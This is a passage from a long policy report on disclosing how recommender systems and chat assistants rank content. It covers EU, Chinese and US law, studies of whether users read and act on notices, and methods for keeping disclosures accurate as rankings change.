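The EU regulated rankings on shopping and booking sites before it passed the DSA. Its 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users requires sites to tell the businesses that sell through them which main parameters determine their rank, and why some matter more than others. If businesses can pay to improve their rank, the site must also explain how payment affects it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that these rules overlap with Article 27 of the DSA but protect only business users, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. Companies can withhold details that would help people manipulate search results in ways that harm consumers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law.

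Consumer law also requires online marketplaces to explain the main parameters behind the order of search results, and their relative importance, in a section that shoppers can reach directly from the results page. Marketplaces must make clear which results sellers have paid to place or move up. These rules cover search results, so they don't clearly apply to a row of "Recommended for you" products on a home page.

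A hotel site that ranks by expected commission would have to tell hotels that higher commission improves their position, and tell travellers that commission is a main parameter of the ranking. It would not have to tell anyone how often commission changes which hotel is listed first.

### China's duty to publish purposes

China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation require services to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their recommender systems. Services must also let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete the labels the service uses to describe them.

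The table compares these duties with the possible contents of a disclosure.

| Duty | Goal | Trade-offs | Who decides or pays | Effects | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 27 | Only if "reasons" covers it | Relative importance of criteria | No | No | When terms change significantly |
| DSA Article 38 | No | Users can compare two feeds | No | No | No |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | No | No | No | In reports for regulators | At least yearly |
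| EU rules for business users | Only if "reasons" covers it | Relative importance of criteria | Payments that affect rank | No | When terms change |
| EU rules for shoppers | No | Relative importance of criteria | Paid places in search results | No | No specific rule |
| China's 2022 provisions | Yes | No | No | No | Official filing, within ten working days |

China's rules are the only ones in the table that clearly require platforms to tell users the recommender's goal, but a company can comply by stating a purpose as vague as "showing people content they like". Disclosures about how the system works can be more informative. In 2025 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, explained that it ranks videos with the same kind of formula as X's, though it left out the weights.

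The provisions also direct services to promote "mainstream values", especially in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. The government therefore sets part of the recommender's goal, and a user who reads only the company's statement of purpose may not realise this.

### US law and the objection to compelled speech

In the United States, the main duties to disclose how rankings work come from state law. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social media platforms to publish information about how they use ranking algorithms. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024 and set to take effect in July 2025, is more specific. Broadly, it requires platforms to explain how they assess users' views of content quality, how they use those assessments in ranking, and what experiments they have run on large numbers of users. Operators learn from such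 experiments what they would lose by changing a ranking, so Minnesota's law comes closer than the EU's to requiring disclosure of trade-offs.

Companies object that these laws force them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the leading case, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions.

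The objection became stronger in 2024, when the Supreme Court found in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms engage in expression when they select and order posts under their own content rules. Few people would want a state to make a newspaper explain why it put a story on its front page, and companies can argue that a feed deserves the same protection. Later that year, a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The appeals court thought these reports would probably force companies to take positions on controversial questions.

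Courts have ruled against companies in other cases. An appeals court upheld the Texas disclosure duty in 2022, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed retailers' challenge to a law that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

Under these rulings, a state could probably require a platform to say that it ranks posts by predicted replies, or that hotels paying more commission rank higher. Both are facts about the company's own product, and the company remains free to use any ranking it likes. The state would find it much harder to argue that a required statement that a feed polarises its users is uncontroversial. In 2024 an appeals court stopped Texas from making pornographic sites display health warnings, partly because the science was disputed. A duty to publish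 the result of a specified test, including its uncertainty, would fall between these two cases.

The comparison with newspapers is also imperfect, because outsiders can read a newspaper's front page but can't see everything a platform shows its users. In *Moody*, the Court left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour counts as expression. A company that tells users that no person decides what its feed promotes may find it harder to argue in court that the feed is its own speech.

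### How platforms comply and auditors check

Platforms' published descriptions tend to name proxies and give their rough order of importance. In the DSA's first years, TikTok's help page sorted its parameters into users' interactions, information about the video, and information about the user such as language and location. Interactions, which may include time spent watching, generally count for more than the rest, according to the page. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, gave a more specific explanation of its main feed in 2023, naming five predicted actions: spending a few seconds on a post, commenting, liking, sharing and tapping on the profile photo. As with xAI's list of reactions, users could not learn from either text how much more a comment counts than a like, or what the company gave up by choosing that weighting.

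The DSA also requires very large services to be independently audited at least once a year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. For recommender systems, the study examined how auditors checked the controls that users are supposed to have, but not whether the descriptions of main parameters were true.

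YouTube's auditors inspected recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced the ranking, but they didn't report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that a control existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't determine whether its options had worked properly throughout the period because they lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. Auditors could become less willing to disclose such doubts, because TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted these limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties.

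Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Auditors may also have improved since the first round. But the audit methods came from financial auditing, where auditors usually assume that a control that works today will keep working unless somebody deliberately changes it. That assumption doesn't suit a recommender that retrains on new data.

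Auditors also can't rely on the explanations a system gives for its recommendations. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. They recommend testing with automated accounts that imitate users. For example, an auditor could have one account watch cooking videos to the end without liking them and another like them but watch only two seconds of each. If watching counts for more than liking, as a platform might claim, the first account's feed should fill with cooking videos sooner.

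Enforcement of Article 27 has not yet settled how detailed a description must be. The Commission has mostly raised the article in wider investigations of shopping sites, including AliExpress and Temu in 2024 and Shein in February 2026. AliExpress promised to make its recommender systems more transparent, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in June 2025. The Commission therefore did not have to rule on whether AliExpress's earlier description was good enough. The Dutch case against Meta didn't settle the question either, because it concerned the choice of feed.

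### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital services. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

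The part closest to recommender systems is Article 17, which covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily visits. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, explains that companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that, as with cookie banners, people will face so many confusing choices that they come to resent the law.

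According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this act and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The think tank ITIF (2026) criticises this act from the other side, calling the category misleading because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. This dispute matters much less for disclosure than for bans and defaults. If a platform stated beside the autoplay switch that autoplay adds, for example, an average of 12 minutes a day, that information would be equally useful whether or not anyone is addicted.

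A less prominent clause might matter more for disclosure. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which is how existing law has come to be interpreted. The proposal also keeps the ban on misleading omissions, so traders can't leave out important information that consumers need for such decisions. A regulator could combine the two to argue that a platform must tell users when its feed is built to maximise time spent, if knowing this would lead them to close the app. A court might well disagree, since the proposal contains no explicit duty to disclose a ranking's goal.

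### Chat assistants

People increasingly ask a chat assistant for a hotel or a news summary instead of scrolling through a list. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in an announcement dated 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). The duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

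Article 27 is not among those duties because, as Rijo explains, Articles 16 to 28 of the DSA bind online platforms, and a search engine isn't one. OpenAI must assess systemic risks and, under Article 38, offer a recommender option without profiling. But unlike a hobby forum with 60 employees, it doesn't have to describe its recommender's main parameters to users. OpenAI also began showing ads to some European users in August. It will have to keep a public archive of them, but for the same reason, the DSA doesn't require it to identify each ad when a user sees it.

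Article 38 may also be difficult to apply to answers written by AI assistants. The DSA defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information, but an assistant can combine ten sources in a paragraph without visibly ranking them. The version without profiling that Article 38 requires could ignore the user's earlier chats and still favour certain sources for everyone.

The 2019 regulation on business users might fill part of the gap. It requires search engines to publish a description of their main ranking parameters for the benefit of website owners, and it defines search engines in nearly the same way as the DSA. OpenAI may therefore already have to publish such a description, though that duty would end if the EU repealed the regulation.

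A list of ranking parameters would not cover every way of favouring a product, however. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how an operator could adjust these probabilities while the model is writing, without retraining it:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λs(w))

Here P(w) is the word's original probability, s(w) is how much the operator wants to promote it, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose an assistant would recommend hotel A in 40% of answers, B in 40% and C in 20%. If λs(w) is 1 for A and 0 for the others, A's share rises to 64%, while B's falls to 24% and C's to 12%. A traveller who asks only once can't see this shift, because the answer looks like an ordinary recommendation.

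Researchers could detect a preference for A by asking many times and varying the order of the hotels. But Camargo proves that researchers can't tell from the answers alone where the preference came from, because a differently trained model with no adjustment could produce identical answers. This result for chat assistants closely parallels Franck and Peitz's argument that a ranking does not reveal the motive behind it.

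Camargo suggests that future rules could require providers to disclose hidden policies that materially affect which companies, arguments or points of view an assistant favours. Users should also be able to tell paid influence from the assistant's ordinary judgment. The paper is conceptual and does not show that any major provider steers answers this way. Nor does it argue that the DSA already requires such disclosure.

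Deciding what counts as material is difficult. Operators give assistants hidden instructions for many harmless purposes, such as answering politely or refusing to help with weapons, and listing them all would bury the few that users care about. Disclosing the effect would be more practical than disclosing the method. An operator could write, for example, "Hotels that pay us come first in 64% of our answers. If we ignored payment, they would come first in 40%." The operator could measure this by asking the same questions with the commercial adjustment switched off. If it had trained the preference into the model, it would need to keep a version without that training for comparison.

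## Whether users notice, understand and use disclosures

A platform can meet every legal duty to disclose and still leave its users no better informed. A disclosure helps someone directly only if that person sees it, understands it, trusts it as much as they should and acts on it. The losses at these steps compound. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users open a panel about the ranking, 100 of them understand it, 50 of those trust it as much as they should, and 10 of those change a setting. The panel would have changed the feeds of 1% of users, although some of the 40 who understood and appropriately trusted it but changed nothing may have sensibly decided to leave their feeds alone.

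### Noticing

People can use a feed without knowing that software ranks it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a study by Eslami and others in which more than half of 40 participants didn't know this about their Facebook feed. That study is about a decade old, and awareness has probably grown since.

Users can know that a feed is ranked without knowing what the ranking does. In a survey of 2,000 people for *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a report by the charity Cybersmile, many felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see. Columbia Journalism Review describes focus groups in which people overestimated their own control. A participant in Indiana said, "It's up to me what I see," while one in New York thought friends had more power over the feed than the algorithm did.

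People say they want recommender systems to explain their results. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree courses to rate 12 possible features of recommender systems and similar software. Only an explanation of the criteria behind a result received a median rating of 5 out of 5. But reading an explanation takes more effort than agreeing with a survey item, so these ratings may not predict whether students would read one.

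Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested what people read by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Terms of service are also where the DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems.

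### Understanding

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a test of system disclosure. Participants saw different explanations of how Facebook's News Feed works. Every version made them more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent. We might expect this, since somebody can learn that a feed favours replies without learning whether another ranking would have served them better.

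Explanations of single items and of the whole system seem to work best together. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Piscopo, Inel and colleagues, 2022) summarises experiments by Radensky and others with a recommender of research papers. People who got both kinds of explanation had a better idea of how the recommender could improve than people who got only one. But the system explanation alone was the most efficient way to spot papers that the recommender had wrongly included or left out.

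More detail helps only up to a point. In *Input or Output*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021) showed three levels of explanation for recommended tweets to 31 people who had scientific publications. The basic level gave a similarity score, the intermediate level added a chart matching the person's interests to words in the tweet, and the advanced level showed the algorithm's steps.

| Rating of the explanation, out of 5 | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
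|---|---|---|---|
| Helps me judge how well the tweets match my interests | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Helps me judge this faster | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.13 |
| Helps me understand what the recommendations are based on | 3.74 | 4.16 | 3.87 |

Besides being long, the advanced level used the same worked example for every tweet, and some of its text was too small to read. In the team's separate analysis of individual differences, people who enjoy demanding thinking were less satisfied with this level than others and made most of the complaints about it. They seem to have wanted details about their own recommendations but found a generic diagram. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that any long technical page will satisfy experts.

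Operators also can't measure understanding by asking people to rate an explanation. In the Google study of the seven aims, Balog and Radlinski found that recipients only partly distinguished the aims. When recipients saw one film at a time, texts that people had written to increase trust got the lowest trust score, 2.76 out of 4, while texts written to help with decisions scored 3.25 on trust. The decision texts also scored higher on transparency (3.37) than texts written to be transparent (3.20), though that gap was not statistically significant. Recipients also rated explanations much higher when they liked the recommended film.

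A better test would have people apply what they have read. An operator could show them two posts with the predicted reactions to each and ask which would rank higher, or ask whether one report cancels 468 likes. Anyone who answers yes to the second question has misunderstood the notice, even if they find it "very clear".

### Trust, and when it should fall

The best-known evidence that detail can lower trust comes from an online course where students graded one another's essays. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, randomly assigned 103 learners to three levels of information about their grade. The first group saw only the grade. The second also read that software had adjusted it for harsh and lenient graders. The third read the same explanation and also saw each grader's original mark and the adjustment.

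| What learners saw | Trust (0 to 6) if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, adjustment and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of detail mattered mainly to learners who were disappointed by their grade. Explaining the procedure seemed to restore their trust, but also showing them the original marks seemed to lower it again. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures were confusing or drew attention back to the disappointing result. The drop in trust from 3.72 to 2.77 is uncertain because the groups were small and the reported tests compare disappointed learners with the rest at each level of detail, not one level with another.

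It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was bad. If three classmates gave an essay 9, 8 and 3, the student has good reason to doubt the final grade, however carefully the software adjusted it. The learners who saw only the description of the procedure may have trusted the grade more because they didn't know how much the graders disagreed. The experiment can't settle this because Kizilcec measured trust but not whether it was warranted.

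The same problem affects a pair of studies of software that estimates mood from writing. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, gave 100 people two versions, one with an overall score and one that also coloured each word by its supposed mood. People expected the second to be more accurate but changed their minds after using it. Both versions used the same model, which was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average. The coloured words made its mistakes visible. Their second paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), reports that transparency undermined the confidence of people who already had a theory of how the software worked, because they fixated on the software's flaws. It helped people who had no theory.

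Springer and Whittaker conclude that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors. This is reasonable advice for helping beginners learn a system, but it would be bad advice for a feed if users need to know about its errors.

People can also trust rankings too much. In *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2025*, a survey by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, 27% thought that a website must be accurate and unbiased if a search engine lists it, up from 20% in 2018. Springer and Whittaker cite a study in which people were more satisfied with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* summarises experiments showing that Facebook's explanations of its ads were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, so a user who trusted Facebook more after reading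 them would have been mistaken. Operators may still like explanations for commercial reasons, since a Microsoft researcher quoted by Piscopo and colleagues said they can raise clicks by up to 40%.

A notice that lowers trust has failed only if the ranking deserved more trust. An operator could test whether notices help users judge rankings by showing some users a notice about a good ranking and others an equally detailed notice about a worse one. Trust should fall more in the second group if the notices work, whereas an equal fall in both would mean the notices had only made people suspicious.

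### Acting

Most people leave default settings alone. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes an earlier trial on a mock video platform where adults could choose between all content and a feed that reduced sensitive content. When the platform preselected all content, 15% switched to the reduced feed, compared with 24% who chose it when neither option was preselected. Both groups had the same options, so the gap came from the default rather than from a lack of information.

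Other figures suggest that people are much more active. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* cites the consultancy MTM's finding that 94% of regular social media users have done something to manage their feeds, though that could include muting a single account. About a quarter of the active X users in the 2023 experiment on political views were using the chronological feed, which is one tap away. Ofcom's research on news found that making meaningful changes to a feed is complex, and that participants didn't think the tools were user-friendly enough.

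Controls also have to work. *The Ranking Effect* cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence recommendations. In 2022 Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons with data from nearly 23,000 volunteers, and estimated that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend its controls to block whole topics. Still, people who pressed "Not interested" and saw little change may have concluded that reading about the ranking was pointless too.

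Solarova and colleagues similarly criticise DSA audits for checking that a control exists but not whether users understand it or notice a difference. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, tried to make the difference visible in a mock version of TikTok. Users could reduce the influence of a type of data, such as their search history, and an icon on each video showed which type had most influenced its recommendation. A "data diary" recorded how their searches and skips had changed what they saw. The 19 people interviewed said such features helped them understand the effects of their actions, but a mock app can't show whether people would keep using the features.

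Users' reactions to a notice can also change the ranking. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The experiment did not involve a disclosure, but a notice that changes what people click on could have similar effects. Operators should therefore measure a notice's effects for months, not only on the day it appears.

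### When admitting a bias makes it worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more if the estimate was high, and suggested about $20 when the students didn't know this and about $24 when they did.

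Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who did not know about it, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning has made exaggeration fair.

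The same researchers found the effect again in 2011 with estimates of house prices. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure made people trust a conflicted adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. But a 2014 study by Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could turn down a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many to do so, and their advice improved.

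Only some of this carries over to ranking. A traveller alone with a phone probably doesn't feel obliged to avoid offending a hotel site. But the staff who set the ranking formula's weight on commission can still feel licensed to exaggerate, and might raise that weight on the grounds that the notice already says "hotels that pay more rank higher". Unlike the estimators, users of a ranking can learn the size of the bias if the operator measures it with a comparison feed. An auditor could also check whether commission changed the positions of more hotels after the notice appeared than before.

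*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) uses an economic model to show that consumers can lose even if nobody's conscience changes. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a product suits 30% of customers, and people buy it only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. A shop publishes its rule of recommending the product to everyone it suits and to three-sevenths of the rest. So 60% of customers get the recommendation, and the product suits half of them, which is just enough to persuade them all to buy.

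Customers believe this recommendation because the shop has published its rule and must keep to it, but on average they gain nothing by following the recommendation. In the full model, the platform benefits from a transparent recommendation algorithm, while consumers may gain or lose depending on what they believed beforehand. This result is theoretical and assumes that customers work out the odds correctly, but it is a good reason to ask both whether people know a published ranking rule and how well the ranking serves them.

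### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure laws in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that most people don't want to study unfamiliar decisions, and that many lack the reading or numerical skills to do so. A notice may be too long, and even a short one competes for attention with all the others a person sees in a day. They think simplifying notices doesn't solve this, because a short text about a complicated matter leaves out important information. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure, they say, because it costs the state little and offends few people, but it can take the place of rules that would work better.

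Much of the evidence above supports them. Their argument is strongest against burying parameters in terms of service and against using a notice in place of safety rules.

The main reply is that a disclosure can work even if hardly any users read it. When the United States required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, so even shoppers who never looked at a label ate less trans fat. Local bans and bad publicity also contributed. Outsiders used the ranking weights X published to correct its former head of product's claim that friends' posts get a fifteenfold boost. If hotel sites had to publish the commissions they take, rivals that take none could advertise that.

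This reply supports a different kind of disclosure from what most apps provide. Tech Policy Press' *A menu of recommender transparency options* sorts disclosures into documentation, data, code and research, each useful to different groups. Journalists and researchers need figures they can compare between companies and over time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies to giving everybody the same long text, but much less to publishing details for the few people who will study them.

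### Layers for one feed

The evidence favours showing everyone a short statement, with more detail for those who want it. Of the 26 participants who commented on the three levels in the tweet study, 23 found it helpful to choose how much they saw. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), a study of 170 people, found that more interactive explanations also raised trust, while presentation style made no significant difference.

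The earlier invented feed, which gives up some engagement for posts that reviewers rate as high quality, could have these layers:

| Layer | Where users find it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Top of the feed, at first use and after major changes | "We mostly show posts we expect you to react to. Change this" |
| Short panel | One tap from the sentence | "We also move up posts that our reviewers would rate highly. They make up 36% of your feed instead of 20%, and people react about 4% less. You can switch to time order here." |
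| Item explanation | Menu on each post | "We expected you to reply to this. It is third in your feed. Without our quality goal it would be eleventh." |
| Full page | Linked from the panel | Weights, how common each reaction is, rejected settings, who decided, measured effects |
| Data and methods | Public download | Past settings, test results and definitions in a form that software can read |

The short panel has a switch because, without a control, users could respond to the information only by closing the app. The item explanation includes a comparison, so users also learn something about the whole ranking. Kizilcec's results suggest offering this explanation when users are likely to be disappointed, such as right after they hide a post.

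Layers could make it easier to hide unwelcome facts. An operator could put "we care about quality" in the first layer and mention its commission only in the fourth, which would be another case of what Guo and Wei call compliance by displacement. To limit this, facts that would change many users' choices should appear in the first two layers. The operator can find such facts by showing the full page to a sample of users and asking what surprised them. It should also check that people who read only the first sentence aren't misled.

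### What nobody seems to have tested

Nearly all of these studies concern explanations of single items, or software other than feeds. Rader and colleagues explained a whole feed, and the students in the fairness interviews said what they would want to know about a site's goals. But there seems to be no published experiment in which a working feed disclosed what it maximises and what it gives up, and researchers followed users through all four steps. The layers above are therefore a reasonable guess based on related evidence.

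An operator could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign users to see no notice, an item explanation, a sentence about the goal, or the goal together with the trade-off. A day later, it would ask users what they remembered and have them predict which of two posts ranks higher. It would also compare users' trust in a better and a worse ranking, and count how many were using a different setting after three months. If 2% of users change a setting anyway, detecting a rise to 3% would take nearly 4,000 people in each group. Most of the laboratory studies had far fewer people, but a large platform could recruit that many in an afternoon.

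## Keeping a disclosure current and checking that it is true

Operators keep changing how they rank content, so an accurate notice can soon become false. In March 2023 Elon Musk said that Twitter would update its recommendation algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". Twitter published code for the algorithm that month, and Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to it, in July 2023 and September 2025. At the pace Musk described, the company would have changed the live system hundreds of times between those two updates.

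### What changes in a live system

When staff change a setting, such as the weight on a reply, any sentence that gives the old weight becomes false, but a more general one like "we rank posts by how likely you are to react" stays true. These changes are the easiest to disclose because staff make them deliberately and can correct the disclosure at the same time.

Changes to weights are hard to describe accurately because weights matter only relative to each other. According to Mick, the creator who tracks X's releases, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew by 29% between August and early December, while the weight on a like rose by 42%. One "not interested" therefore weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December. If X had announced that it now penalises uninteresting posts more heavily, that would have been true compared with copied links, whose weight stayed at 20,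 but false compared with likes.

A ranking can also change without anyone deciding that it should, because operators retrain their models on new data. Suppose a model is retrained during an election campaign, when people reply to political posts more often. It would predict more replies to those posts, which might then rise from 10% of the feed to 15%, although staff haven't changed any weights. The statement "about 10% of your feed is political" would become false, even though "a reply has a weight of 5" was still true. Operators can also replace a model with a better one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. Such a model could reorder the feed while the published weights stayed the same.

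Experiments give different users different rankings at the same time. If an operator runs 40 independent tests and each includes 5% of users, 87% of users are in at least one, so a description of the standard ranking may not be exactly true for most people. X's 2025 code contains an optional step, off by default, that raises each weight by a random percentage that differs between users and changes daily. If X switched it on, no single table of weights would be accurate for every user.

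Changes to a language model that labels posts are especially hard to see. An operator can change which posts are labelled as spam by rewriting the model's instructions or swapping in a newer model, without touching the ranking code. The disclosure "We remove posts labelled as spam" would remain true even if the number of removed posts doubled. A label's name reveals little about its criteria. For example, Bekavac and Mayer describe leaked files in which Meta's AI agent Muse refers to a "safety blocklist" that includes the websites of the BBC, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

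These models may also label the same post differently if run again. X stores one set of labels for each post, so an auditor checking why a post disappeared would need the stored labels, not new ones. Other platforms may soon have the same problem, since Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook and Instagram.

### When to update the description

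An operator should correct a notice immediately if a change makes any sentence in it false, however few people the change affects. For example, if a hotel site says that hotels can't buy a higher place and then starts selling higher places in 1% of searches, it needs to tell its users.

The operator also needs to measure gradual changes. It could take a random sample of 10,000 feed requests and rank the same candidate posts with both the version its disclosure describes and the one it is about to release, then count how many of the first ten posts differ. If eight of the old ten remain, 20% have changed. Both versions have to rank the same candidates because otherwise most of the differences would come from posts written in the meantime.

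The operator also needs a threshold, such as a 15% change in the top posts, above which it reviews the disclosure. Comparing each release only with the one before it could miss gradual change. For example, if each release replaces a tenth of the top posts, none would trigger a review, even though the changes can add up to more than 15% over several releases.

| Release | Change since the previous release | Change since the original disclosure | Change since the last disclosed version, if the operator updates at 15% |
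|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 19%, so it updates |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 19%, so it updates |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 10% |

If each release changes 10% of the top posts, 59% (0.9⁵) of the original posts remain after five releases and 41% have changed. An operator that compared each release only with the one before it would never reach the 15% threshold for updating its disclosure. One that compared each release with the last version it had disclosed would update twice.

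The 41% figure is correct if each release replaces posts at random and none of the replaced posts return. If every release replaced different posts from the original list, half would be gone, and if later releases undid earlier ones, the total change could be close to zero. The operator therefore has to run the comparison rather than add up the changes.

X's penalty for "not interested" shows the same kind of drift in a real setting. According to Mick's figures, it grew by 10% between August and late September, another 10% by mid-October, 2% by early November and 5% by early December. Together, these steps of at most 10% raised the penalty by 29%.

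Measuring the list is still better than measuring the weights, because a large change in a weight may not change the order of posts. In the earlier two-post example, raising only the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708 leaves the pleasant post ahead of the contentious one. In Li and Gao's simulation, X's 2026 weights also barely changed the order of tweets.

The comparison can miss some changes, though:

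- The same ten posts can appear in a different order. If the first and tenth posts swap places, the test finds no change, but by the exposure formula used for the job applicants, 16% of the attention has moved.
- A new version may gather different candidates. The operator should therefore run a second comparison in which each version chooses its own.
- An average of 3% could mean a 30% change for a tenth of users. X recently began testing new posts from accounts with under 50,000 followers only on people who read the post's language, which might barely affect the average feed but matter a lot to some authors.

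The test can also raise false alarms. An old model gets worse at predicting reactions as slang, news and habits change, so its list will drift from the current model's even if the operator's goals stay the same. If the lists differ a lot, the operator should check each sentence of its disclosure but needn't rewrite those that are still true. To choose a threshold, the operator could train the same version twice and see how much the two lists differ by chance. If they differ by 6%, a threshold of 5% would be too low.

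Labels need a similar test. The operator could have the old and new models label the same fixed set of posts. Suppose the old model labels 20 of 1,000 posts as spam and the new one labels 25, with 15 in common. The total has risen by only five, but ten posts have gained the label and five have lost it.

### Version dates, change logs and notices about experiments

Each disclosure needs a date and a version number that links it to the system it describes. Old versions should stay online so that a creator whose reach fell in October can read the description that applied then. Dated versions would also help auditors, such as those who couldn't judge TikTok's controls because they lacked evidence about changes to the system.

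A change log should report what the change did to the feed as well as what engineers did to the code. For the invented feed that gives up some engagement for quality, an entry might read:

> **12 October 2026, version 14.** We retrained the model that predicts your reactions. When both versions rank the same posts, 19% of the posts in the first ten now differ from those in version 12, which we last described on 1 September. High-quality posts have fallen from 36% to 33% of the feed. Our goals and weights have not changed.

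Most users won't want to read about every change. An operator that releases new code weekly would send 52 notices a year if it announced every version, and people would soon ignore them. It could instead notify everyone only when a sentence in the short panel changes, and record other changes in the log.

Experiments are harder to disclose, because people who know what a test is measuring may behave differently and spoil the result. An operator could tell users in advance that it tests rankings, what share of users are currently in a test, and what it will never test without asking. It could also show each user a list of completed tests. If an experiment makes a sentence in the disclosure false for some users, the operator should show them a corrected version while the experiment runs. A notice would not be nearly enough for a test that might expose people to serious harm, such as one that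 withholds a safeguard against repeated videos about suicide.

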